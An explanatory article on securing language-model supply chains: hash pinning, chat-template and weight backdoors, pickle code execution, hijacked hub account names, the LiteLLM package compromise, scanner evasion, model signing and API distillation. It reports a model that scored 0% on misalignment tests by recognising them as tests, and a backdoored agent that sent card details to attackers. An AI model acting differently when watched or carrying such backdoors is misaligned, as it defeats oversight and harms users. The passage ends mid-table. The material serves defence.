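# Treating a language model as untrusted: verifying its provenance, checking for poisoning and limiting extraction through APIs

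## What treating a model as untrusted means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process, rather than a programmer, adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Most organisations that use such a model did not train it and cannot see how its makers did. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet see the requests coming in, but often not who sends them or why. Treating a model as untrusted is a way of working without this information. It borrows from an approach to computer security known as zero trust, and consists mostly of checks on files, behaviour and the conduct of customers.

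### Who hands what to whom

A hospital might use two models. The first drafts discharge letters from patient records. Those records must stay in the building, so the hospital downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to copy, and runs it on its own server. The hospital rents the second, a stronger model that runs on another company's machines, to answer staff questions that contain no patient data.

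Real hospitals already do the first of these things. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama model from Meta that University Medicine Magdeburg put on its own server in March 2025. About two months later, the model had 322 registered users. The usual reason to pay for a hosted model as well is quality. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* compares models on radiology reports. The open-weight models offered more control over data and versions but did worse than the hosted GPT-5.3 Chat.

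Several parties help produce and distribute the model the hospital downloads. The developer trains it. Often another team then fine-tunes it, which means training it further, for much less time, on examples of the job at hand, such as discharge letters. When Google announced a tool for signing models in April 2025, it noted that different teams and sometimes different companies handle these stages. Someone else may then shrink the model to fit modest hardware. The Magdeburg model has about 90 billion weights, which take up 180 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but the server's graphics card holds only 80 gigabytes. Quantisation, which rounds each weight to fewer bits, reduces the total to about 45 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. A model hub stores all these versions and serves the downloads, and the largest hub is Hugging Face. The hospital is the deploying organisation, and its doctors and clerks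 are the end users.

What arrives from the hub is a bundle:

- weights, usually by far the largest part
- a tokenizer, the vocabulary and rules that cut text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes
- configuration, the settings that describe the model's architecture and how to run it
- a chat template, a short program that lays out a conversation in the format the model saw in training
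- loading code, which some models need before other software can open them

Chat templates and loading code are programs that the hospital's server runs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) points out that Python's pickle, a common format for saving models, can execute arbitrary instructions when a user opens the file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that a chat template runs on every call, before the model processes the user's text. In GGUF, the usual single-file format for quantised models, they note that the template is stored in the same binary file as the weights. A changed tokenizer can also alter how a model splits up dangerous strings, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

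The rented model stays with its hosting provider. The hospital's software sends text through an API (application programming interface, an agreed format in which one program makes requests of another), and the provider runs the model and sends back an answer. Providers commonly charge by the token. The hospital has no model files to examine, and the provider knows the hospital mainly as an account with a key and a payment method.

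### Distrust without suspicion

An organisation treats a component as untrusted by default when it relies on the component only after a specified check has passed, and limits its access even then. For the letter-drafting model, the hospital might require that the files match an approved list, that someone has read the chat template, and that the model has handled a set of test letters acceptably. Because every check has gaps, the model still gets no internet connection afterwards and sees only the records of the patient in question.

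The principle comes from *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide to securing office networks from NIST, the US standards institute. Under this approach, an organisation never trusts a user or device implicitly, keeps re-evaluating whether to trust it, and gives it only the access its task needs. NIST illustrates the weakness of a single checkpoint with an airport, where everyone who has passed security can move around the boarding area and is treated as trusted. It advises making the trusted area as small as possible.

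Airport staff screen every passenger without assuming that each one is carrying a weapon. Similarly, the hospital distrusts the model because it knows very little about it, which implies nothing about the developer's character. A bad file can come from an attacker, but also from a broken download or a volunteer who converted the model with the wrong settings. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, March 2026 joint guidance from the cyber agencies of eight countries, recommends reputable suppliers and in the same passage tells organisations to "treat all content sourced from the web as untrusted". These recommendations are consistent because a good reputation lowers the risk without removing it.

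Hosting providers have their own reasons for distrust. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and collect training material for their own. In one typical prompt, they asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and reason transparently. A hospital finance department could innocently send the same prompt, but the volume and repetition across hundreds of coordinated accounts revealed the operation. Anthropic also says that training one model on another's outputs is a widely used and legitimate method, so a provider cannot treat the technique itself as proof of bad intent.

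Zero trust fits the provider's side of the relationship less well. NIST wrote its principles for work inside an organisation or with partners. It excludes anonymous and consumer-facing services because a company cannot impose its internal rules on the general public, though it says some of these rules can extend to registered customers. A provider therefore cannot inspect the hospital's computers before answering a question, but it can verify the account, limit what the account may do and monitor its activity.

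### Four questions that people run together

"Can we trust this model?" usually bundles several of these:

1. Are these the approved files?
2. Who made them?
3. Is their behaviour safe?
4. Is this client using the service as agreed?

A hash answers the first question. It is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a different one. If the hash of tonight's file equals the hash on the hospital's approved list, the file is the approved one, but it could still be bad. If the hospital approved a bad file, the hash will keep matching. NCSC New Zealand makes a similar point about downloads, where a matching hash rules out changes since publication but not earlier ones. The check also covers only the files somebody chose to include. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026),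 deployments commonly sign and verify only part of a release, such as the weights, while templates and metadata remain open to alteration. Signing and verifying the whole bundle stops the attack in that paper.

A digital signature is the usual tool for answering the second question, who made the model. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the signing software computes a hash of the file and signs that short value with a key, so anyone can later confirm that the key's holder vouched for exactly this file. But a language model often has more than one maker. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that developers sign the full-size weights, while many users run a quantised copy, usually from a third party. The third party can sign its copy too, which identifies it as the publisher but doesn't show whether the copy is faithful to the original, because a dishonest publisher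 can produce an equally valid signature for a doctored copy.

The hospital has to test a model to learn how it behaves, because neither a hash nor the developer's name shows this. Even a famous developer can release a model that invents drug doses, and a sound model can come from an unknown volunteer. Test results apply only to the files that the hospital tested, so it also needs to confirm that nobody has replaced those files since.

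The last question concerns people and accounts rather than models, and the provider cannot answer it just by identifying the client. If a thief copies the hospital's API key, the provider sees a valid key from a customer in good standing. A genuine customer can also break the terms of service under its own name.

### The argument for distrust as the default

An organisation should check any model it has reason to suspect. Checking every model is harder to justify, and the case for it rests on four premises, some stronger than others.

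**Weights cannot be read like source code.** Google calls a model "an uninspectable collection of weights". The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), written for American hospitals, warns that static code analysis, which searches a program's text for known kinds of fault, is insufficient for models because their faults are "often behavioral, not syntactic". Researchers are getting better at interpreting what goes on inside models, however. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, judged in mid-2026 that one new interpretability tool was already worth using in audits before deployment, but recommended it as a source of hypotheses that would then need independent validation. Experts can therefore make out parts of what a model has learned, at some expense, but a hospital's IT department usually can't.

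**Many organisations depend on the same few suppliers.** *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 942.1 million cumulative downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, and found that 69% of the new fine-tunes and adaptations it tracked in February 2026 started from Qwen. A fault in a popular base model could reach many products whose users have never heard of that model.

Users of a popular model often notice when something is wrong with it, but this protects other users less than one would hope. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source code for 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in use in at least one project, and more than 5,000 code repositories that referred to a flagged model. When they analysed the recurring ways in which developers load these models, they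 found no sign of anyone verifying provenance. Some of those references may predate the warnings, and a flag does not prove harm, but the models stayed in the code after the warnings were public. Download counts are also poor evidence of scrutiny because, as Lambert and Brand caution, automated systems and repeated pulls inflate them.

**A compromise can stay dormant.** A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Fogel and colleagues changed only the chat template in tests on eighteen models. With the trigger present, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average; without it, there was no measurable loss. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small edits to a trained model's weights can also plant a backdoor. A hospital that tested such a model on a hundred letters without the trigger would see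 only normal results.

The most encouraging evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which reported in January 2026 that audits before deployment can catch a model trained to sabotage the company. The word "overt" in the report's title matters, though. These models had been trained to sabotage openly, and the auditors were specialists at a leading developer. A model that misbehaves only on an unknown phrase gives an auditor much less to find. Audits can also mislead in a different way. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the head of an interpretability team, recounts how a Claude model scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it could tell that they were tests. This premise seems to me-

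rit the most confidence of the four.

**Checks cost less than incidents.** This is the weakest premise as it stands, because it is true of only some checks. A check pays for itself when its cost is below *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the component is compromised, *d* the chance that the check catches it, and *L* the loss that catching it avoids. To take invented figures, if an incident would cost a million euros and a check catches half of all compromises, a check costing 500 euros is worth running once *p* exceeds one in a thousand. But hospitals don't know *p*, and they can't calculate it from counts of flagged files on a hub. NCSC New Zealand cites a 2024 incident in which users of a compromised AI library unknowingly installed software to mine cryptocurrency. A small hospital could still reasonably reply that most models are fine and that its two IT staff have other work.

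The reply is a good argument against checks that take a lot of work, but a poor one against quick checks. Comparing a hash takes minutes and a computer can do it unattended, so it is worth doing even if *p* is tiny. Thorough behavioural testing takes skilled people, so the amount of testing has to depend on the stakes. The Health Sector Coordinating Council sorts uses of AI into four levels, from email autocomplete at the bottom to the control of ventilators and insulin pumps at the top, and lets small and rural hospitals start from a baseline set of questions. A model that drafts letters for a doctor to review every time would probably sit at the second level. If the hospital later let the same model recommend medication doses automatically, it would move up to the third level, and the tests it passed for drafting letters would no longer be enough.

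## Pinning a model to exact files

Pinning a model means fixing it to one exact set of files, so that nobody can change what the server runs without the hospital noticing. For the letter-drafting model, the pin is a list of hashes, one for each file in the bundle, plus a rule that the server loads only those files.

A name such as ExampleLab/Letters-8B, made up of an account and a model title, doesn't pin a model to exact files, because software that requests it gets whatever the account is currently publishing under that name. A version label such as "v2" is more specific, but the publisher can usually move it to different files. A hash depends only on a file's contents, so the hospital can use one to pin even an unsigned model. It can't do this for its rented model because it has no files to hash. The nearest substitute is a dated model name from the provider, but the hospital has to trust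 the provider to keep the same model under that name.

### From download to load

Models on Hugging Face live in Git repositories. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, gives every saved state of a repository (a commit) an identifier that it computes from the contents and their history. A branch is a label that normally moves to the newest commit. Software that asks for a model by name alone gets the latest commit on the main branch, which may differ from yesterday's. Pinning replaces this with a fixed procedure:

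1. Choose one commit and request it by its identifier. Hugging Face's libraries have a setting for this called `revision`.
2. Compute a hash of every file that arrives, usually with the SHA-256 algorithm.
3. Write the file paths and hashes into a manifest, and keep it with the deployment's own records, along with the source, the date and the name of whoever approved it.
4. Copy the files to an internal mirror, meaning storage that the hospital controls, and have the servers load from there.
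5. Before each load, compute the hashes again and compare them with the manifest.

The second step lets the hospital check the files against its own hashes instead of relying on the hub to send the right ones. Requesting a commit doesn't provide this check, even though the commit identifier depends on the files' contents.

The comparison in the last step has to confirm that the folder the server is about to load contains exactly the files in the manifest, with the same paths and hashes. A weaker check, which confirms only that every file in the manifest is present and unchanged, would let an attacker add a file. Some libraries look for files by name and use whatever they find. For example, Hugging Face's Transformers library will use a separate chat-template file if the folder contains one.

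An intruder who can replace both the weights and the manifest can defeat the check, so the manifest should be stored where the model server cannot write to it. The model files should be on read-only storage, because otherwise someone could swap them between the check and the load. Hashing a 45-gigabyte model takes only about 45 seconds at one gigabyte a second. Google recommends verifying signed models before any use, including further training, and it makes sense to check hashes at the same points.

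The mirror also keeps the model available if its owner deletes it from the hub. But a mirror that automatically refreshes from the hub by name does not protect against a bad update, because it will copy the bad files too.

### Account names that change hands

When an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) checked the Hugging Face models that Vertex AI, a Google service for running models in the cloud, offered to deploy, and found several whose owners had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned account names, uploaded a model under the old model's name and had Vertex AI deploy it. Code inside the model opened a connection back to their own machine, which gave them access to the isolated environment where the model was running. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where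 they obtained the permissions of the model's endpoint. These would have given an attacker initial access to the customer's cloud account.

They then searched GitHub and found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models by names that anyone could register. Kaggle, another Google platform, also listed such models. A customer of one of these catalogues could receive a hijacked model without visiting Hugging Face.

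If an owner deletes the account, requests for the model fail and the hospital's software breaks, so somebody will notice. It is more dangerous when a company transfers its models to a new account, perhaps after a merger, and deletes the old account later. The hub redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the hospital's software keeps working. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirect stops and the hospital receives the stranger's files instead, without ever having an outage.

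Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have gone and stops Vertex AI from deploying them. They describe only their own demonstrations, not real attacks, but they say anyone who fetches models by name is still at risk. Pinning a commit removes most of that risk. The stranger's repository doesn't contain the old commit, so the request fails. If the stranger did upload the old commit, the hospital would get the old files.

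### Everything besides the weights

Fogel and colleagues made models inaccurate by editing the chat template, so a hospital that had hashed only the weights would have found nothing wrong. They added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds, and Hugging Face's scans raised no warning when they uploaded poisoned models.

An altered template can make a model act against its user, which is worse than spoiling its answers. The researchers used one with a web-browsing agent, a model that operates a browser for its user, and asked the agent to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's card details to a server the researchers controlled and then completed the purchase normally. Four runs is a very small sample, but on a larger benchmark of agent tasks, the hijack succeeded in 61%, 69% and 19% of triggered cases for three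 different models. The effect is therefore real but depends a good deal on the model.

A GGUF file's hash covers both the weights and the template, but if a repository stores them as separate files, the template needs its own line in the manifest. Before approving a model in either format, somebody should compare its template with the one in the developer's official repository. Fogel and colleagues recommend this check and have released a tool for it. Organisations often customise templates for good reasons, and every local edit then shows up as a difference. The hospital can avoid this by comparing the templates before making its own edits. Hubs may also be able to single out unusual templates for review, since the more than 1.8 million GGUF files that Hugging Face hosted in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

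The hospital also needs to pin the tokenizer and the other small files. An adapter, a small set of extra weights produced by fine-tuning, changes the behaviour of the base model it attaches to. Its settings often identify the base model only by its hub name, so the hospital has to pin both the adapter and the base model. If the loading code is in a different repository from the weights, the hospital needs to pin a commit of that repository too.

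Pinned loading code can still change its behavior if it fetches instructions from the internet. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. The repository's instructions told users to run a loading script, which first ran decoy code that resembled model training, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows machines, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker could replace the command at any time without editing the repository, so the script's hash would have stayed the same. Cutting off the server's internet access before running any loading code would have blocked the fetch.

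### Pickle and safetensors

Some weights files are also programs. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out when the file is loaded. Some instructions hold values temporarily, and others import a Python function by name and call it with those values. A legitimate file uses these calls to rebuild its arrays of weights, but the format doesn't limit which functions a file can call. An attacker can choose a function that runs operating-system commands while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

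*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) dates public warnings about this to 2011. It also reports that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file. Those repositories received 2.1 billion downloads a month. Two years earlier the figure was 500 million, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). The 2.1 billion overstates the exposure, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that also offered a safetensors version. Repositories with only pickle accounted for somewhat more than 400 million.

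Safetensors, a file format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores arrays of numbers and one block of descriptive text, with no instructions to carry out, so reading the weights no longer means running somebody's program. The format doesn't affect what the weights compute, the chat template or any separate loading code. It also doesn't help if a tool opens an old pickle file left in the folder. Kellas and colleagues found that publishers who convert a model often keep the pickle version, and that people who fine-tune recent models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3 sometimes add a pickle file with their training settings. The hospital can leave such files out of its mirror.

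Software can also mishandle the text that accompanies the weights. In January 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on three libraries, from NVIDIA, Salesforce and a group that included Apple. All three would run code that an attacker had hidden in a model's metadata or configuration file, and the Salesforce and Apple libraries worked only with safetensors. The libraries passed descriptions straight from the model to Hydra, a tool that builds parts of a program from a written description, without restricting which functions the descriptions could name. The makers have fixed all three, and by December 2025 Unit 42 had found no malicious model that exploited them. Unit 42 also found that models on Hugging Face use over a hundred Python libraries, almost 50 of which rely on Hydra in some way, so similar faults may well remain.

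Some models exist only as pickle files. PyTorch, the main library for building such models, now defaults to a restricted loader that calls only functions on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model this loader would reject. Some libraries, such as the text-analysis library flair, have responded by turning the protection off for their users. Kellas and colleagues instead built PickleBall, a tool that reads a library's source code to work out which functions its models legitimately need. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's restricted loader, and blocked all 84 malicious ones.

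### How well file scanners do

A scanner inspects a model file for signs of malicious code. ModelScan and PickleScan list the functions that a pickle file would call and check them against a blocklist. Fickling also analyses the file without running it, but flags much more as suspicious by default. ModelTracer loads the model and monitors what it does to the operating system.

Kellas and colleagues tested some of these tools in 2025 on the 336 models just described. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun ran a larger test in *ShadowPickle* (2026), using 3,000 harmless models and 3,000 that they had made malicious with new techniques. The table also includes PyTorch's restricted loader, and its refusal to load a model counts as an alarm.

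| Tool | 2025 test: malicious models missed (of 84) | 2025 test: false alarms (of 252) | 2026 test: malicious models missed (of 3,000) | 2026 test: false alarms (of 3,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) | 3,000 (100%) | 0 |
| PickleScan | not tested | not tested | 3,000 (100%) | 0 |
| Fickling | not tested | not tested | 0 | 2,834 (94.5%) |
| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 | 319 (10.6%) | 0 |
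| PyTorch restricted loader | 0 | 95 (37.7%) | 961 (32.0%) | 54 (1.8%) |

ModelScan performs respectably in the 2025 tests and very poorly in the 2026 tests because Pradhan and colleagues designed their attacks to avoid blocklists. However, all of their attacks require the victim to also install a package or download an extra file chosen by the attacker. Among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, they found only 31 that included the usual file listing packages to install. The restricted loader's 961 misses all came from a variant in which the extra package replaces a function that the loader trusts. An uploaded example of this variant also passed all five of Hugging Face's scanners. A hospital that installs packages only from its own pinned list would not meet the attacks' requirement.

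ModelTracer's results differ for another reason. It raises an alarm when a model starts another program or opens a network connection, among a few other things, but treats reading and writing files as normal. Its score therefore depends on what the attacks in the test do.

All 95 of the restricted loader's false alarms in the 2025 test came from four libraries, and most of the models involved were for images or audio. The harmless models in the 2026 test were popular text-generation models, and the loader refused only 1.8% of them. The 2026 figure is more relevant to a hospital choosing a language model, and it suggests that leaving the restricted loader on causes little inconvenience.

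Blocklists are hard to keep complete because Python has so many functions that an attacker can abuse. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 133 that could be used in a pickle file, and almost all of them got past the scanners. Even with the best-performing scanner, 89% got past.

Scanners also have flaws. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reports three in PickleScan, each rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. A scanner has to read a file exactly as PyTorch will, but in two of the three cases PickleScan stopped with an error on a file that PyTorch would load without one. PickleScan's maintainers received the report in June 2025 and released a fix in September. JFrog advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason, which would have contained both of those flaws. JFrog, which sells scanning products, defends blocklists, arguing that strict approved lists slow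 developers down and tempt them to bypass the controls. The flair library's decision to switch off the restricted loader gives this argument some support, but PickleBall's results suggest that better approved lists are possible.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 of the models the hospital considers is malicious. With ModelScan's error rates from 2025, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is malicious to about one in 8,700. If the attackers use the 2026 techniques, ModelScan passes everything and the chance stays at one in 1,000. Scanning is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, as long as nobody treats a clean result as approval.

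### The software around the model

A pinned model still runs inside ordinary software, much of which comes from public package indexes. LiteLLM, for example, is a gateway, which lets an organisation send requests to models from many providers through one interface. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* cites 95 million downloads in one month. A gateway is an attractive target because it needs API keys for every provider it connects to.

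At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded a doctored version of LiteLLM (1.82.7) to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program imported the affected part of the package, but installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger it, according to Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026).

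Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were up for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* dates the quarantine to 13:38, three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems, and this longer window is safer to use.

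Users' exposure to the attack depended largely on whether they had pinned LiteLLM. Anyone who installed it during the window without specifying a version could have received the doctored package, as could anyone whose other software installed it as an unpinned dependency. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, was not affected because its dependencies are pinned. Reading the source code on GitHub would not have revealed the attack, because that code was clean. The attacker had apparently taken over a maintainer's PyPI account and uploaded the packages there directly. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran in its build system.

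Pinning a version number would have been enough in this case. If users also pin the package's hash, they don't have to rely on the index to keep the same files under the same number. Pip, Python's standard installer, can refuse any package whose hash is not on a list. LiteLLM has since published hashes for the releases it checked and started signing its Docker images. It advises users to fetch the key for checking those signatures by commit hash, since the reliability of a release tag depends on the rules that stop people from moving it.

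### Hard cases

Suppose the hospital has approved the full-size model but needs a quantised version to fit its graphics card. The quantised file has a completely different hash, so comparing hashes cannot show whether it came from the approved model. The hospital can use a volunteer's quantised copy if it treats the copy as a new model of unproven origin and tests it from the beginning. If the staff have time, a better option is to quantise the pinned original files themselves, using a pinned version of the conversion program, and add the result to the manifest. That way, they don't have to trust someone else's conversion. If the program produces identical output every time, a colleague can repeat the conversion and confirm that the hashes match.

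Pinning software can leave known security flaws unfixed. In May 2024 a researcher disclosed a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, that let code hidden in a chat template take over the machine. Version 0.2.72 fixed it. An organisation that stayed pinned to an earlier version would have remained exposed, even though every hash check passed. Old software becomes more dangerous as people discover its flaws, whereas old weights keep computing the same thing. Each pin therefore needs a review date and an owner who follows security notices. Each update needs a new approval, with new hashes and fresh tests.

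Updating immediately is also risky, as LiteLLM's users found. Waiting a few days before routine updates would have kept them from installing the doctored versions, because others discovered those within hours. The hospital should probably skip the delay when an update fixes a flaw that attackers already know about.

Pinning does not protect against a bad first download. If the hospital had pinned the fake Privacy Filter, the hashes would have matched at every load. The hospital could not have relied on the repository's popularity either. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two automatic-looking patterns. HiddenLayer also found six earlier repositories with a nearly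 identical script, several with names that borrowed from well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

Before pinning the files, the hospital can reduce this risk by following the link from the developer's own website instead of searching the hub, and by first opening the files on a machine with no network connection or stored passwords. Neither precaution would reveal a behaviour that someone had planted in the weights. The manifest becomes useful again once somebody else discovers the problem. HiddenLayer published the hashes of the malicious files, so an organisation that had kept manifests could search them and learn within minutes which machines to wipe.

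## Signatures and provenance records

The hospital's manifest can't show that its files came from the developer named on the download page. A digital signature can link them to that developer. The publisher signs the files with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. It takes further evidence to show that the key belongs to Meta or IBM.

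### Signing and checking a model

In June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a common format for signatures on models. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, and works with any file type because it treats a model as a folder of files. The process runs as follows:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the folder, including the configuration and tokenizer.
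2. It writes the paths and hashes into a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the public key or certificate in one small separate file, which the publisher uploads next to the model.
5. The hospital specifies whose signature it expects, and its software checks that this party signed the manifest.
6. The software hashes the hospital's own copy of the files and compares the results with the manifest.

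Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signature verification on one of IBM's Granite models. The first check succeeds, but after someone deletes the configuration file, the second fails with a signature mismatch, even though the weights are unchanged. Red Hat also explains why one signature should cover the whole list of files. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine files from different releases, and every signature would still be valid.

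The hospital may want to check only some of the files, such as the safetensors weights but not an old pickle copy. The format allows this, but the server must then load only the checked files. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite models, excludes only Git's bookkeeping files from the check.

Signing a model takes little time beyond hashing it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports timings from a large server. Llama 3.1 8B, a 30-gigabyte repository, took only 1.5 seconds to hash and sign, partly because the server could read files from memory. The 2.3-terabyte repository of Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes. The signature accounted for about half a second in both cases, and checking one took about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing.

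### Keys, certificates and keyless signing

The simplest way to sign a model is with a key pair alone. The hospital has to get the public key from a source it trusts, and the publisher has to protect the private key for as long as anyone relies on it. A thief who copies the private key can sign anything, and every user then needs to know that the key can no longer be trusted.

A certificate makes the first of these jobs easier. It is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a named organisation, so the hospital can trust one authority instead of collecting keys from every developer. Large organisations often run their own authority. A publisher can also sign its own certificate, but then nobody else has confirmed the name on it. With either kind, the publisher usually still has to protect a long-lived private key.

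Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets developers sign without storing a long-lived private key, a method called keyless signing. As Meiklejohn and colleagues describe it, the developer's computer creates a new key pair for each signing. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming control of the account. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and links the new public key to that account in a certificate that typically lasts 10 minutes. The developer signs the manifest, sends the signature and certificate to a public log called Rekor, and never needs the private key again.

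The signature can still be verified years after the certificate expires, because the log entry records the time of signing and the hospital's software can confirm that the certificate was valid then. An attacker who finds the private key the next day can't use it to sign a new model, and would instead try to steal the account that obtained the certificate. The hospital also has to trust the identity provider and Sigstore itself.

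I think most small publishers are better off with Sigstore, because an email account with two-factor authentication is easier to protect than a key file.

OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), an interview with the project's lead, Mihai Maruseac, also recommends it as the default. The project supports the older methods because many organisations already have their own signing systems and don't want to replace them to sign models.

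### What the public log reveals

Rekor only adds entries to its log. It hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. Changing an old entry would change the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry to the root. For a log of a billion entries, the proof contains only about 30 hashes, so the hospital can check it without downloading the log.

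The idea comes from the web, where public logs of every certificate issued were part of the response to a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites. A website's owner can find a fraudulent certificate in the log and act, though the log doesn't prevent one from being issued. Similarly, a model developer that monitors Rekor for its own name will see any signature it didn't authorize. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model as if the company had approved it.

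All this depends on someone checking the log, which includes only the signatures submitted to it. Someone who steals a long-lived key can sign a model without logging the signature, and the key's owner may find out only when a tampered copy turns up.

### From who signed to how it was made

A signature on a list of hashes shows who vouched for the files, but not how they were made. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes claims about a file's integrity from claims about the process and inputs that produced it and claims about its properties, such as a test score. Each claim becomes an attestation when someone signs it. The paper qualifies each one with "as attested by identity A" because a signature shows who made a claim but not whether it is true.

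Attestations commonly use in-toto, an open format in which the subject lists the hashes of the files concerned and the predicate contains the claim about them. An OMS manifest is an in-toto statement, so the same format can also carry a claim such as "this model is a 4-bit quantisation of that one". SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build process resists tampering. Its build records identify the build system and its inputs. At the higher levels, the build system signs the record, which makes it harder for one developer to falsify. For a model, the inputs would include the training data, the training code and any base model, each with its hash.

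If every party keeps such records, they form a chain from dataset to base model to fine-tune to quantised copy. The chain is most useful when a model or dataset turns out to be bad, because an organisation can then search for everything built on it. Nguyen and colleagues found that 136 of the flagged models in their study had served as the base for 419 others. OpenSSF is developing a tool called GUAC that does this kind of search. In the current signature format, each file holds only one claim, so a model with a complicated history could need tens of files. Version 2 is meant to combine the claims in one file. In July 2026 the designers were still discussing the layout, and one proposal had a flaw that would let somebody delete a line from the file.

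The best way to check a claim about a process is to repeat the process. Liu and Tsai examined whether outsiders could do this for quantisation in 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, and only 19 model cards named the release of the conversion program. By the study's standard, nobody could verify any of the 198 from the published record.

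The gap looks fairly easy to close. For four repositories from one publisher, Liu and Tsai supplied the missing details, which were the precision chosen for each array of weights and a compiler setting that affects rounding. They then reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on a common type of processor. But when they used the same text to recompute the calibration statistics that guide the rounding, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, so a publisher has to supply the statistics file along with its hash.

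Almost no one can repeat the training of a large model. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that trainers publish a short cryptographic commitment to their dataset, so that they could later prove whether a particular document was in the committed set without revealing the rest. That would help in a copyright dispute, but the hospital would still have to trust the trainer's claim that training used only this set. Researchers have built cryptographic proofs of the training run itself, though as of 2025 none had scaled to large models at a reasonable cost.

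### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both now extend to AI. Model cards often contain similar information, but as IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* points out, they are text files written for people, and software can't easily use them.

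In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum list of contents for AI. It covers the models, datasets, infrastructure and security measures, among other things, and includes a signature from whoever wrote the document. The author need not be the model's producer. An author without access to the model files should mark the hash as unknown. The fields differ a great deal in how far a recipient can check them:

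| Field | What the hospital can check | What it has to take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
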